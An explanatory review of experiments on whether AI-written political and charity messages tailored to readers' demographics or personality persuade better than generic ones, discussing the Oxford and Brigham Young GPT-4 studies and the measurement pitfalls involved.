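# Demographic Tailoring of AI-Generated Political Messages: Evidence, Publication Norms and Deployment Rules

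## What demographic tailoring is and how its effect is measured

Demographic tailoring means writing a message to suit its recipient's age, sex, education, religion, party or similar attributes. Politicians did this long before computers, for example by talking about pensions in a retirement home and tuition fees on a campus. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent writing, have made tailoring cheaper because they can write a separate appeal for every voter on a list. In an example from the University of Oxford (2024), a 28-year-old liberal woman with a college degree and no religion gets a very different message than a religious, conservative 61-year-old man who finished only high school. Studies have to test whether those two messages persuade better than one good message sent to both people, and the result depends heavily on what researchers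 compare the tailored messages with.

Microtargeting, a broader term than demographic tailoring, means choosing or writing a message for a small group or one person based on data about them. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) gives the example of a party that offers family aid to families and student benefits to students. It also counts mobilization as microtargeting, in which a party identifies its likely voters and urges them to turn out without trying to change anyone's mind. Campaigns can also tailor messages to psychological traits such as extraversion (personality tailoring) or to a person's earlier opinions. Personalization is the general word for all of this. The practice is common enough that Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Parties Target?*, could study it in Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 113 national elections in 95 countries. Research on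 whether it persuades has lagged behind, and Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, called that research relatively scarce and scattered.

Until recently, microtargeting mostly meant using data to decide who saw which of a campaign's existing advertisements. A language model can instead write new text for each recipient, using facts about them that its user includes in the prompt, the text to which the model responds. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, built an application that did this live. Participants filled in a questionnaire, the application copied some of their answers into a prompt, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote an argument of around 200 words to persuade "person X". A separate system message, which holds the standing instructions for every exchange, included an instruction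 to use the attributes without mentioning them.

A campaign that generates messages with AI is not limited to material it has already prepared. However, each message reaches its reader untested, and its content depends on the model's prediction of what would convince, say, a religious 61-year-old.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Persuasion experiments randomly assign participants either to read a message or to join a control group, which reads nothing or something irrelevant. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the groups differ beforehand only by chance, a gap between their average answers that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the message. This gap is the persuasive effect. If support for a policy averages 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the control group and 55 among those who read the message, the effect is 5 percentage points (pp). Relative figures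 can make differences look larger. A message with an effect of 6 pp is 50% more persuasive than one with an effect of 4 pp, but it moves average opinion by only 2 pp more. Some studies ask people how convincing they find a message. This perceived persuasiveness is easier to measure, but it can differ from how much the message changes people's opinions.

Every estimate carries sampling error, which researchers express as a confidence interval. The usual 95% interval is calculated by a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, estimated that a presidential campaign advertisement in 2016 shifted vote choice by 0.7 pp on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.7 pp. The interval extends about two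 standard errors each way, from roughly −0.7 to 2.1 pp, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a two-point shift, which could matter in a close race.

Beating a control group doesn't show that tailoring works, because a tailored message may succeed by being well written and might have done just as well without the tailoring. It should be compared with a generic message written with equal skill to persuade people in general. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier researchers found this comparison hard to arrange because people who wrote tailored messages during a study introduced delay and a human social element. The tailored and generic messages therefore differed in more than their fit to the reader. A language model can write both under nearly the same instructions.

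Some designs add false targeting, in which the message is tailored to attributes the recipient does not have. If accurately targeted messages are more persuasive than falsely targeted ones, fit matters to readers. This doesn't show that tailoring is worth doing, because a message written for somebody else may just be a bad message. To learn whether using its data made messages more persuasive, a campaign needs to compare tailored messages with a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts made that comparison and found no significant advantage on average for GPT-4's tailored messages.

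The generic message used for comparison also has to be a strong one. Campaigns look for strong messages by pretesting: they show possible advertisements to survey samples before paying to distribute them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 such experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, with 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. A campaign that pretests has no reason to send everyone a randomly chosen advertisement, so a study that compares tailored messages with a random one overstates what tailoring adds.

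The other difficulty is sample size, because the gap between a tailored message and a strong generic one is likely to be a fraction of either message's full effect. Argyle and colleagues describe their design as well powered to detect differences of 2 percentage points or more. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so detecting a gap of 0.5 percentage points with the same design would take about sixteen times as many participants. An experiment of ordinary size that finds "no significant difference" can therefore rule out a large benefit from tailoring but not a small one.

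### What tailoring can gain

Tailoring pays only if different messages work best on different people. Researchers call differences between groups in their response to the same message effect heterogeneity, and the possible gain from targeting follows from it by simple arithmetic. Let w(g) be the share of voters in group g, and E(g, m) the effect of message m on that group. Then

Gain = Σ w(g) × max E(g, m) − max Σ w(g) × E(g, m)

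where the sums run over the groups and each maximum is over the available messages. The first term gives every group its own best message. The second gives everybody the one message with the highest average effect. Take two groups of equal size and two messages:

| | Message A | Message B | Best message for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 pp | 4 pp | 6 pp (A) |
| Group 2 | 4 pp | 5 pp | 5 pp (B) |
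| Average | 5 pp | 4.5 pp | 5.5 pp |

A campaign that can send only one message should send A, which moves voters by 5 pp on average. Targeting raises the average to 5.5 pp. The 0.5 pp gain comes entirely from group 2, which makes up half of the voters and receives a message that moves them 1 pp more than A does.

Now suppose B moves group 2 by 3 pp instead of 5. A is then more persuasive in both groups, so the gain from tailoring is zero. The groups still differ in how persuadable they are, since A moves one by 6 pp and the other by 4 pp, but a campaign cannot exploit that difference by changing the wording. Tailoring helps only when the messages rank differently in different groups.

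The formula also assumes that the campaign knows which message works better for each group. With the original numbers, a campaign that mixed up the groups would send B to group 1 and A to group 2. Each group would move by 4 pp, compared with an average of 5 pp if everyone received A. If the campaign matches each voter correctly with probability p, the average effect is 4 + 1.5p pp. Matching at random therefore gives 4.75 pp, and tailoring beats sending everyone A only when p is above two thirds.

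The first term of the formula needs to change for generated messages, because a language model writes one new message for each reader instead of picking the best item from a tested menu. That message may be better or worse than anything on the menu, so the gain can be negative even when the model has correct data about the reader.

Real advertisements have misfired in this way. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) reanalyzed climate advertisements aimed at Republicans. The researchers reproduced the advertisements' overall effect, then used a machine-learning model to look for groups that responded differently. In some groups the advertisements strengthened the belief that climate change is happening, and in others they weakened it. Party affiliation, ethnicity and age best predicted the direction of the effect, so "Republicans"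 was evidently too broad a description of the audience.

### The evidence before generative AI

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin traces political microtargeting to Barack Obama's 2008 primary campaign against Hillary Clinton, but Cambridge Analytica made it notorious. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, this consulting firm, which promoted its psychological profiling of voters, used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. The press then reported extensively on the power of such operations. However, having the data does not show that the messages based on it changed votes, and *Study*, an MIT News article on later research, notes that scholars could not say clearly whether the advertisements had worked.

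The best-known experiments on personality tailoring from that period tested advertisements for cosmetics and phone games. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three advertising campaigns on Facebook. The platform did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes, using a database that linked Likes to personality questionnaires. Liking "Stargate" went with introversion, for example, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. In the first study, women with either kind of Like saw a beauty retailer's advertisements, written for introverts or for extraverts. The campaign reached about 3.1 million users and produced 390 purchases. Users whose advertisement matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as users with a mismatched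 one, but matching made no difference to clicks.

That ratio comes from a false-targeting comparison, but the counts in the paper allow a stricter one, between targeting and showing everyone the better of the two sets of advertisements. That set, designed for introverts, sold to about 15.9 of every 100,000 introverts it reached and 11.4 of every 100,000 extraverts, or 13.6 overall. Showing each audience its own advertisements sold to 15.1 per 100,000, about 11% more. The whole difference comes from extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the advertisements for extraverts and 90 after seeing those for introverts, in audiences of similar size. Chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

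The other two studies also found that matched advertisements did better, though by smaller ratios. Advertisements for a crossword app that matched users' openness to experience led to 1.31 times as many installations as mismatched ones. The third study compared a game company's usual slogan, which promised "intense action", with a calmer one written for the game's mostly introverted audience. The calmer slogan led to about 1.2 times as many installations. This last comparison does use a generic message, though not necessarily a good one. Further analyses by Matz and colleagues suggest that the new slogan's general appeal does not explain the whole difference.

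Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised the more basic objection that Facebook had not delivered the advertisements at random. Once an advertiser has defined an audience, the platform's algorithm selects which members see each advertisement, favouring those predicted to respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, and a difference in sales may come from the people rather than the wording. *The A-B Test Deception* describes the same flaw in the experiments that platforms offer to advertisers, where each advertisement goes to its own optimized mix of users. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. That may be right, but without random delivery the campaigns cannot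 isolate the effect of the wording the way a survey experiment can.

Coppock and colleagues had that control because they assigned the advertisements themselves. In 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they showed representative samples of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans either current presidential campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. They tested 49 campaign advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved opinion of its target candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. More important for tailoring, the effects varied little across experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.07 scale points for candidate favorability and 2 percentage points for vote choice. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and Independents responded to a similar degree. The researchers concluded that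 campaigns should think carefully before spending heavily on targeting.

Their data do not rule out some benefit from targeting. Democrats' opinion of a candidate improved more after pro-Democratic advertisements than after pro-Republican ones, although Republicans showed no corresponding pattern. When the researchers split the favorability results by party and by residence in a battleground state, the standard deviation of the effects doubled to 0.15 points, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were equal (P = 0.0002). The equivalent test for vote choice did not reject it, but the *Errata* correct that P value from 0.96 to 0.0961, which is much closer to rejection. The surveys also did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics, so they cannot rule out an effect from the kind of matching that Matz and colleagues tried. And nearly all Americans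 probably had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by the autumn of 2016, so one more advertisement was unlikely to change it much, however well tailored.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) makes the related criticism that research on digital platforms still concentrates on average effects and often neglects the subgroups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment that found no average effect on turnout, although closer examination showed different effects in different subgroups.

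*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, examines messages about policies rather than candidates and comes close to measuring the two terms of the gain formula directly. According to MIT News, more than 23,000 people first took part in a pretest. Some received only basic information about a policy, and the others also watched one of many video ads about it. One set of videos concerned the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the other universal basic income. The researchers then used the responses to train a machine-learning model to predict which video would work best on which people. In a second phase, with over 5,000 participants, they compared a control group with people who saw the video that had done best overall in the pretest, a video chosen at random, or the video the model selected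 for someone like them based on one to four personal characteristics.

Choosing the video by a single attribute, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single video, according to MIT News, though the benefit varied substantially between the two policies. On immigration, Gilbert + Tobin reports, the targeted videos were more than twice as persuasive as the best single video. By contrast, the review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes from existing work that microtargeted messages rarely beat the most persuasive message for the whole population.

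The benefit of targeting also depended on the campaign's task. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the targeting model to choose which issue to raise with each person, as a party with a broad platform might. They found no evidence that this worked better than sending everyone the same pretested advertisement. It clearly beat a campaign that used neither pretesting nor targeting, so a comparison with that campaign alone would have made microtargeting look successful.

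Adding attributes beyond party brought no further benefit. Perhaps party already separates the people who accept one argument about immigration from those who accept another, so age or moral values add little. The reason may also be statistical, since finer groups contain fewer pretest participants, which makes the estimates for each group noisier and leads the model to match more people with the wrong video. In this study, a campaign could have gained the full advantage of tailoring by using party alone, which many US voter files already contain.

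David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News that the method is harder to use in politics than in commerce, because a company learns whether a customer bought the product while a campaign has little reliable information about attitudes and votes. Tappin and colleagues addressed this by pretesting messages on 23,000 people. A language model that writes a tailored message on request has no such pretest results to use. It relies on links between groups and opinions learned in training, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier measurements in which models captured those links poorly for narrow demographic groups.

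## Single messages: the Oxford and Brigham Young experiments with GPT-4

Hackenburg and Margetts ran their July 2023 experiment without a pretest, so it tested demographic tailoring in its cheapest form, which any campaign with a voter list and access to a language model could use. A team at Brigham Young University made a similar comparison in 2024, and European researchers have since tried it with charity appeals.

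### How the Oxford experiment worked

The final data cover 8,587 US adults, whom the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first reported ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Earlier microtargeting studies had used similar attributes, and campaigns can find them in voter databases.

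Each participant was randomly assigned one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. All the messages on an issue argued for the same position, whatever the reader already thought. The digital privacy messages, for example, opposed stronger privacy rights.

A second random draw assigned each participant to one of four groups. The control group (10%) read no message, 16% read a generic message, 10% read a falsely targeted one, and 64% read a message tailored to their real attributes. For the tailored messages, the application gave GPT-4 one, three, five, seven or nine of those attributes, with equal probability. All participants then answered five questions about the position.

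These shares imply about 5,500 readers of accurately tailored messages but about 1,370 readers of generic ones, or about 340 per issue. The precision of the main comparison depends mostly on the smaller group.

For both tailored and generic messages, the researchers asked GPT-4 for around 200 words and told it to choose its arguments, tone and style strategically and to pass as human. For the tailored messages, they also described it as an expert in microtargeting and told it not to mention the reader's details. These extra instructions could account for part of any difference between tailored and generic messages. The falsely targeted messages help check for this because they used the same instructions as the tailored ones, but with the wrong data.

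Hackenburg and Margetts call the generic version the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote a new one for each reader in that group, and the researchers used them all without selecting the best. Tailored messages therefore had to beat only an average generic message from GPT-4, which is an easier standard than the pretested video that Tappin and colleagues used.

### Where the generic message won

The table gives the persuasive effect of each kind of message in percentage points. The last column gives the P value for accurate targeting against the generic message, which is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the two were equally persuasive.

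| Issue | Accurate targeting | Generic | False targeting | Accurate minus generic | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | +1.65 | 0.171 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | −4.65 | <0.001 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | −2.75 | <0.042 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.66 | 0.547 |
| All four issues | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | −1.37 | 0.226 |

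The bottom row is an average that gives more weight to the issues measured more precisely. On average, the generic messages were more persuasive than the tailored ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The generic messages were significantly more persuasive on China and NATO, and the tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive on any issue.

We can learn little about tailoring from the renewable energy results, because support in the control group was already so high that any message could hardly raise it. Excluding this issue doesn't reveal an advantage for tailoring, however. In a simple average of the other three issues, the tailored messages were 1.9 points behind.

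Falsely targeted messages were the least persuasive overall. Generic messages were about twice as persuasive (P = 0.016), but the gap between accurate and false targeting was not significant (P = 0.152). This gap also varied widely by issue. Using the reader's real attributes instead of false ones raised the effect from 0.96 to 5.62 points on NATO (P < 0.001) but made no difference on digital privacy.

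Giving GPT-4 more attributes to tailor to did not clearly make its messages more persuasive. Each additional attribute was associated with a 0.13-point increase in the persuasive effect (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine attributes were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one (P = 0.805). No single attribute was more useful than the others, so a message tailored to party did about as well as one tailored to occupation.

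The researchers also tested whether tailoring worked better on some groups than others. They found no significant differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, but tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older significantly more than younger people. The age difference may be real, perhaps because GPT-4 represents older people more accurately, but it needs replication. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. Comparing age groups also doesn't show whether tailored messages persuade older people more than generic ones do, which a campaign would need to know.

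### What the null result excludes

The following calculation from the reported figures gives the range of gains and losses that the result allows. A P value of 0.226 corresponds to an estimate 1.21 standard errors away from zero, so:

Standard error ≈ 1.37 / 1.21 ≈ 1.13 pp

95% interval ≈ −1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13 ≈ −3.6 to +0.9 pp

At the upper end of this interval, tailoring adds 0.9 points to the 6.2 that a generic message achieves, an improvement of about 15%. At the lower end, it removes more than half of the generic message's effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large average benefit. The 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found for their targeted videos would be more than 4 points here. A benefit of half a point remains possible, and a campaign might still want it because the tailoring itself costs almost nothing.

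The generic messages won significantly on two issues and lost significantly on none, yet their overall lead is not significant. The most likely reason is that the pooled estimate allows the effect of tailoring to vary from issue to issue, so the disagreement among the four results widens the interval. The individual P values imply standard errors of roughly 1.1 to 1.4 points for the four differences. If the researchers had combined them on the assumption that tailoring has the same effect on every issue, the standard error of the average would be about 0.6 points, and the lead would be significant. The pooled P value implies a standard error nearly twice that. If this explanation is right, there is fairly good evidence that GPT-4's tailoring did harm on these particular issues, and much weaker evidence about what it would do on other issues.

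The average can also hide a benefit on a particular issue. By the same method, the interval for digital privacy runs from about −0.7 to +4.0 points. As with the two policies that Tappin and colleagues studied, the benefit of tailoring may depend on the issue. A campaign could not easily exploit this without a pretest to identify the issues where tailoring helps.

The finding about additional attributes is weaker than it may appear. The interval for the effect of each additional attribute runs from about −0.07 to +0.33 points. If the relationship is linear, the experiment cannot rule out a gain of 2.6 points from adding eight attributes to the first. The direct comparison of one attribute with nine shows no sign of such a gain, but each group contained only about 1,100 people.

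The comparison between accurate and false targeting is even less conclusive, with an interval from about −0.6 to +4 points. It is not evidence that readers don't care whether a message fits them.

### Why tailoring may have failed

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The simplest is that the strongest argument for a position may depend little on who reads it. An argument for sanctions on China that convinces a young Democrat may also convince an old Republican. Messages would then have similar effects on different readers, and tailoring the argument to each reader would add little.

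Another possibility is that GPT-4 was wrong about what particular groups believe, and so tailored its messages to the wrong opinions.

The third explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training in which a developer trains a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Research cited by Hackenburg and Margetts suggests that this can push a model toward the most common view in a group. A model might then be right about the average Democrat but write messages that most actual Democrats would find stereotyped or off-putting.

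The results favor different explanations on different issues. On NATO, messages tailored to readers' true attributes were far more persuasive than those tailored to false ones, so GPT-4 had some relevant information about the groups. Yet its accurately tailored messages still did worse than its generic ones. Perhaps tailoring replaced a broadly convincing argument with a narrower one that was only partly right, which would combine the first and third explanations. On digital privacy, accurately and falsely targeted messages were equally persuasive, as one would expect if the reader's attributes had no bearing on the question.

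Stereotyping alone does not easily explain the result for additional attributes. If GPT-4 mainly turned attributes into clichés, adding more of them should have made the messages worse, because a message for a churchgoing Republican farmer aged 60 offers more chances to go wrong than a message for a Republican. The estimate instead points to a slight improvement.

Readers' impressions suggest that the tailoring was faint. The researchers asked participants who would find the message persuasive, on a scale from someone very different from them to someone very similar. Accurate targeting raised the share who chose "somewhat similar" by 4.3 points over generic messages, a small but detectable difference (P = 0.001). Most participants thought that messages of every kind would persuade people both like and unlike themselves. Readers of accurately tailored messages were also 3 points more likely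 to think that an AI had written them (P = 0.012). People tend to think less of a text when they suspect an AI wrote it, so tailoring may have slightly reduced the messages' credibility.

*Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), an interview about the experiment, discusses whether better data would change the result. Campaigns that work with consultancies or technology companies can obtain estimates of personality, views on specific issues and browsing histories. Hackenburg thought it unlikely that such data would bring a significant return if basic attributes brought none, though he added that somebody should test it. His inference is open to doubt, because a person's existing opinion on an issue is much closer to what a persuader needs to know than their age or gender, and the experiment did not supply it. Hackenburg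 expected that tailoring might work better in a longer conversation, where a model has more chances to use what it knows.

### How far the Oxford result extends

The sample was balanced by sex but leaned liberal and Democratic. This matters for the absolute effects, since few people in such a group still need to be persuaded to support renewable energy. It matters less for the comparison of tailored with generic messages, because both went to the same mix of people. The tailored messages might still have done better in a sample with more Republicans, although the researchers found no difference by party. About 4% of those who entered the study left before answering the final questions, and a sensitivity analysis showed that their leaving could not account for the results.

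A greater limitation is that the experiment used one model and one way of instructing it. Hackenburg and Margetts expect their findings to be a lower bound on what language models can do with microtargeting. Teeny and Matz cautioned against treating the result as conclusive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed and said they had never concluded that personalization is ineffective. They also treated the technology as potentially dangerous, releasing the application's base code only case by case.

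A newer model would probably write more persuasive messages than GPT-4 did in 2023, both tailored and generic. The difference between the two could grow, shrink or stay the same. So "lower bound" reasonably describes how persuasive a tailored message can be, but not necessarily how much the tailoring adds.

Participants were also paid to read what they saw. Margetts pointed out in the interview that political messages online compete with everything else on the screen. Other survey experiments share this problem. After an eight-week field test of a chatbot, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) concluded in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that survey experiments likely overstate the persuasive risk from AI. Tailoring might also work by getting people to read a message in the first place. A message about tuition fees could attract a student who would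 scroll past one about taxes, even if both were equally persuasive once read. An experiment that puts one message in front of each participant cannot detect this effect.

### The Brigham Young experiments

Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on school teaching with 1,819. Their samples roughly matched the US census on gender, age and race, and had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, which removes the main objection to the Oxford sample. They also used GPT-4, but had it always argue against the participant's own opinion, which is closer to what people usually mean by persuasion.

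The researchers first had to measure opinions. In the immigration study, participants answered three questions, about spending on border security, the number of immigrants the country should admit, and rules for businesses that sponsor visas. The school questions concerned parents' control over controversial topics, teachers who bring their political views into the classroom, and the time schools spend on such topics. Participants who favored more immigration then read a case for less, and vice versa. Participants answered the same questions again afterwards, so the researchers could measure each person's change instead of only comparing final answers between groups. This reduces the noise from earlier differences between participants.

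The researchers tested four persuasive strategies:

- a generic message, which GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader;
- a microtargeted message, for which it received the reader's answers on age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology;
- a conversation of six turns in which it argued directly for the other side;
- a conversation of six turns in the style of motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons for changing.

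Control participants either read a message about board games or chatted with the model about them. Each of the six groups had a little over 300 people in each study. The two conversational strategies were meant to test "elaboration", the mental effort people put into considering an argument. One influential theory links elaboration to stronger and more durable persuasion. The researchers expected the four strategies to be increasingly persuasive in the order listed, from the generic message to motivational interviewing.

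The results did not follow that order. The strategies moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, except that motivational interviewing had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. Generic messages, microtargeted messages and direct argument had similar effects, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest of the four. The same pattern held when participants said how likely they were to vote for a candidate who took the position the model had argued for. The main text plots the estimates for generic and microtargeted messages without giving separate numbers, and describes them as roughly equal, with no significant difference in either study.

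A programming error in the immigration study sent every participant with a neutral opinion a message in favor of more immigration, when half should have received the opposite. Argyle and colleagues corrected the error for the school study. The error is unlikely to matter much, since the strategies also did not differ significantly among people who began with liberal or conservative views.

After the experiments, Argyle and colleagues recalculated the smallest difference they could detect, lowering it from 2 points to about 1.5. They infer that any gain from tailoring must be very small. It would be very small by the standards of the theories they tested, but 1.5 points is 38% to 60% of the total effects they observed. The experiments might easily have missed a benefit even if microtargeted messages were a third more persuasive than generic ones. The Oxford experiment is more informative on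 this point because it had more participants and its estimate favored the generic message.

In the Brigham Young experiment, the personal data changed how GPT-4 presented its arguments but hardly changed the arguments themselves. The researchers converted each text into a list of 1,024 numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results so that similar texts lay close together. Microtargeted and generic messages formed separate clusters. When the researchers had a related model, GPT-4o, summarize each text's main argument in one sentence and repeated the analysis on the summaries, the clusters overlapped strongly.

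Argyle and colleagues see this as a strength of their design because it kept differences in argument quality from distorting the comparison. That is fair if the purpose is to isolate the effect of presentation. But if different people respond best to different messages, the choice of argument probably matters more than the tone. Someone worried about wages and someone worried about crime may need to hear different things about immigration. If GPT-4 gave both of them much the same argument in different words, these experiments tested a limited form of tailoring. They are good evidence that asking the model to tailor adds little, but weaker evidence about a campaign that first decides which argument suits whom and then has a model write it.

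The researchers advise against reading too much into their results. They suggest that some hard-to-obtain background information might matter more than the usual demographics, or that personal information might persuade only when a person uses it, because of the bond this creates. The experiments also had no false-targeting group, so they cannot show whether a badly matched message would have done worse.

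### A later test with charity appeals

Two fundraising experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also used false targeting. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-4.5, to write social media posts of up to 280 characters for six cancer research charities. They divided people into 24 groups by age, gender, political leaning and religiosity, and asked the model to suit each post's tone, language and message to one of these groups. Human writers produced posts to the same specifications.

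Each participant saw six posts at once, one for each charity, without knowing who had written them. Three came from GPT-4.5 and three from people, and each set of three had one generic, one personalized and one falsely personalized post. The falsely personalized posts were drastically mismatched, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would get a post written for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman. In the Oxford experiment, a falsely targeted message might have used only one wrong attribute.

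Participants could then divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. The stakes were tiny and the researchers supplied the money, but the task measured behavior, while the political experiments measured only what people said they thought or would do.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts did not raise significantly more in donations than generic ones, and false personalization reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts (P = 0.010). That is almost 25% more, or about a quarter of a cent.

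The averages in the second result combine posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people, and only the human posts were new, so the result does not show that AI tailoring worked. Caffier and colleagues reused the AI posts from the first experiment, where personalization had shown no significant advantage. The first set of human posts came from 16 writers with academic training in behavioral science, who had to address many different groups. The second came from 164 ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. The researchers think this closer match between writer and reader explains the gain.

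Other measures support that reading. In the second experiment, participants rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's generic posts at 4.94 on a seven-point scale and its personalized posts at 4.93, and they were about equally likely to press "Like" on either. Personalizing the human posts did produce significantly more favorable reactions. However, a direct test found no significant difference between human and AI posts in the effect of personalization on donations, so the donation data cannot establish that personalization helped only the human posts.

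The penalty for false personalization was also inconsistent across measures. Falsely personalized AI posts received clearly lower persuasiveness ratings in both experiments, with an average of 4.55 in the second. But donations in the second experiment were nearly the same for falsely personalized and generic posts, at 11.0% and 11.1% of the bonus.

Seeing six posts side by side may have made participants more sensitive to small differences than they would be on a real feed, where a charity appeal appears among unrelated posts. Because the bonus was fixed, each cent given to one charity left a cent less for the others, so the experiments measure which appeal wins a share of the money better than they measure whether an appeal makes people more generous. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to send the generic appeal when they are unsure whether their information about a donor is correct.

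## Studies in which tailoring helped: personality-matched messages and online debates

Some experiments found an advantage for tailored messages. Most tailored messages to personality instead of demographics, and asked people how persuasive a message was without checking whether it changed their opinion. The main exception is a set of online debates in which GPT-4 received data similar to that used in the Oxford experiment.

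### Advertisements written for a personality type

Sandra Matz, who led the 2017 Facebook studies, returned to personality tailoring once language models could write the advertisements. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 very short prompts, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic".

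They mainly tailored messages to four of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. They left out the fifth, neuroticism, because an advertisement for emotionally stable people would also appeal to anxious ones. For messages about exercise, they used regulatory focus, which is whether a person cares more about gaining something good or avoiding something bad. For political appeals on climate change, they used moral foundations, which are five concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) that people weigh differently when judging right and wrong.

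In the table, β is how many standard deviations the response to a matching message rises when the trait rises by one standard deviation.

| Study | People | Messages | Participants' task | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone ads | Say which of two ads, for opposite ends of a trait, works better | Extraversion β = 0.40, openness 0.36, conscientiousness 0.29; agreeableness not significant |
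| 1b | 471 | Same ads | Same, with some people told about the AI | Extraversion 0.29, conscientiousness 0.20, openness 0.16; agreeableness 0.00 |
| 2 | 192 | Sneaker ads, exercise messages, climate appeals | Same; for climate, divide 100 points among five appeals | Sneakers: openness and extraversion 0.19 each. Exercise: not significant. Climate: fairness 0.25, authority 0.22, loyalty 0.17 |
| 3a | 192 | iPhone ads | Rate ads one at a time and name a price | Extraversion: 0.35 for ratings, and $33 more per standard deviation |
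| 3b | 196 | Climate appeals | Rate appeals one at a time and name a donation | Political ideology: 0.18 for ratings, and $2 more per standard deviation |
| 3c | 320 | iPhone ads and climate appeals | Rate only one message of each kind | Ratings 0.25 and 0.23; price and donation not significant |
| 4 | 297 | Ads for a trip to Rome and for sneakers | Rate a personalized and a generic ad | Personalized ad better for Rome; not significant for sneakers |

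Matz and colleagues tested 33 effects, of which 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Their total of 1,788 participants counts some people twice, because the participants in study 4 came from studies 3a to 3c.

In every study except the last, people judged messages tailored to different kinds of reader, with no generic message for comparison. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the effect comes from matches and how much from mismatches, a limitation of any false-targeting comparison.

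Study 4 does compare personalized advertisements with generic ones. The researchers invited back people whose personality scores they already had, identified each person's most extreme trait and asked GPT-3.5 to write an advertisement tailored to that trait. For people low in conscientiousness, an advertisement for a weekend in Rome suggested sleeping in and forgetting about schedules. Each participant rated a personalized advertisement and one of five generic ones, in random order.

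People who saw the personalized Rome advertisement first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw the generic one first, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. When the researchers compared each person's responses to the two advertisements, the gaps were about half as large, at 0.24 points and $58. The personalized sneaker advertisements scored slightly higher than the generic ones, but the difference was not significant. This study's evidence that tailored messages work better than generic ones therefore comes from advertisements for one holiday.

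That comparison may also be flawed. The published examples include a generic Rome advertisement of about 70 words, which ends in hashtags, and three personalized ones of about 95 to 120 words. If the other advertisements followed this pattern, the personalized ones also gave people more reasons to visit Rome. The researchers did not compare the political appeals with a generic version.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested only political advertisements and only one trait, openness to experience, which is how far a person prefers new experiences to familiar ones. They took 1,552 advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021, scored each with a language model that predicts how much a text appeals to open people, and then selected ten. British participants rated the persuasiveness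 of the ten on a five-point scale and filled in a personality questionnaire.

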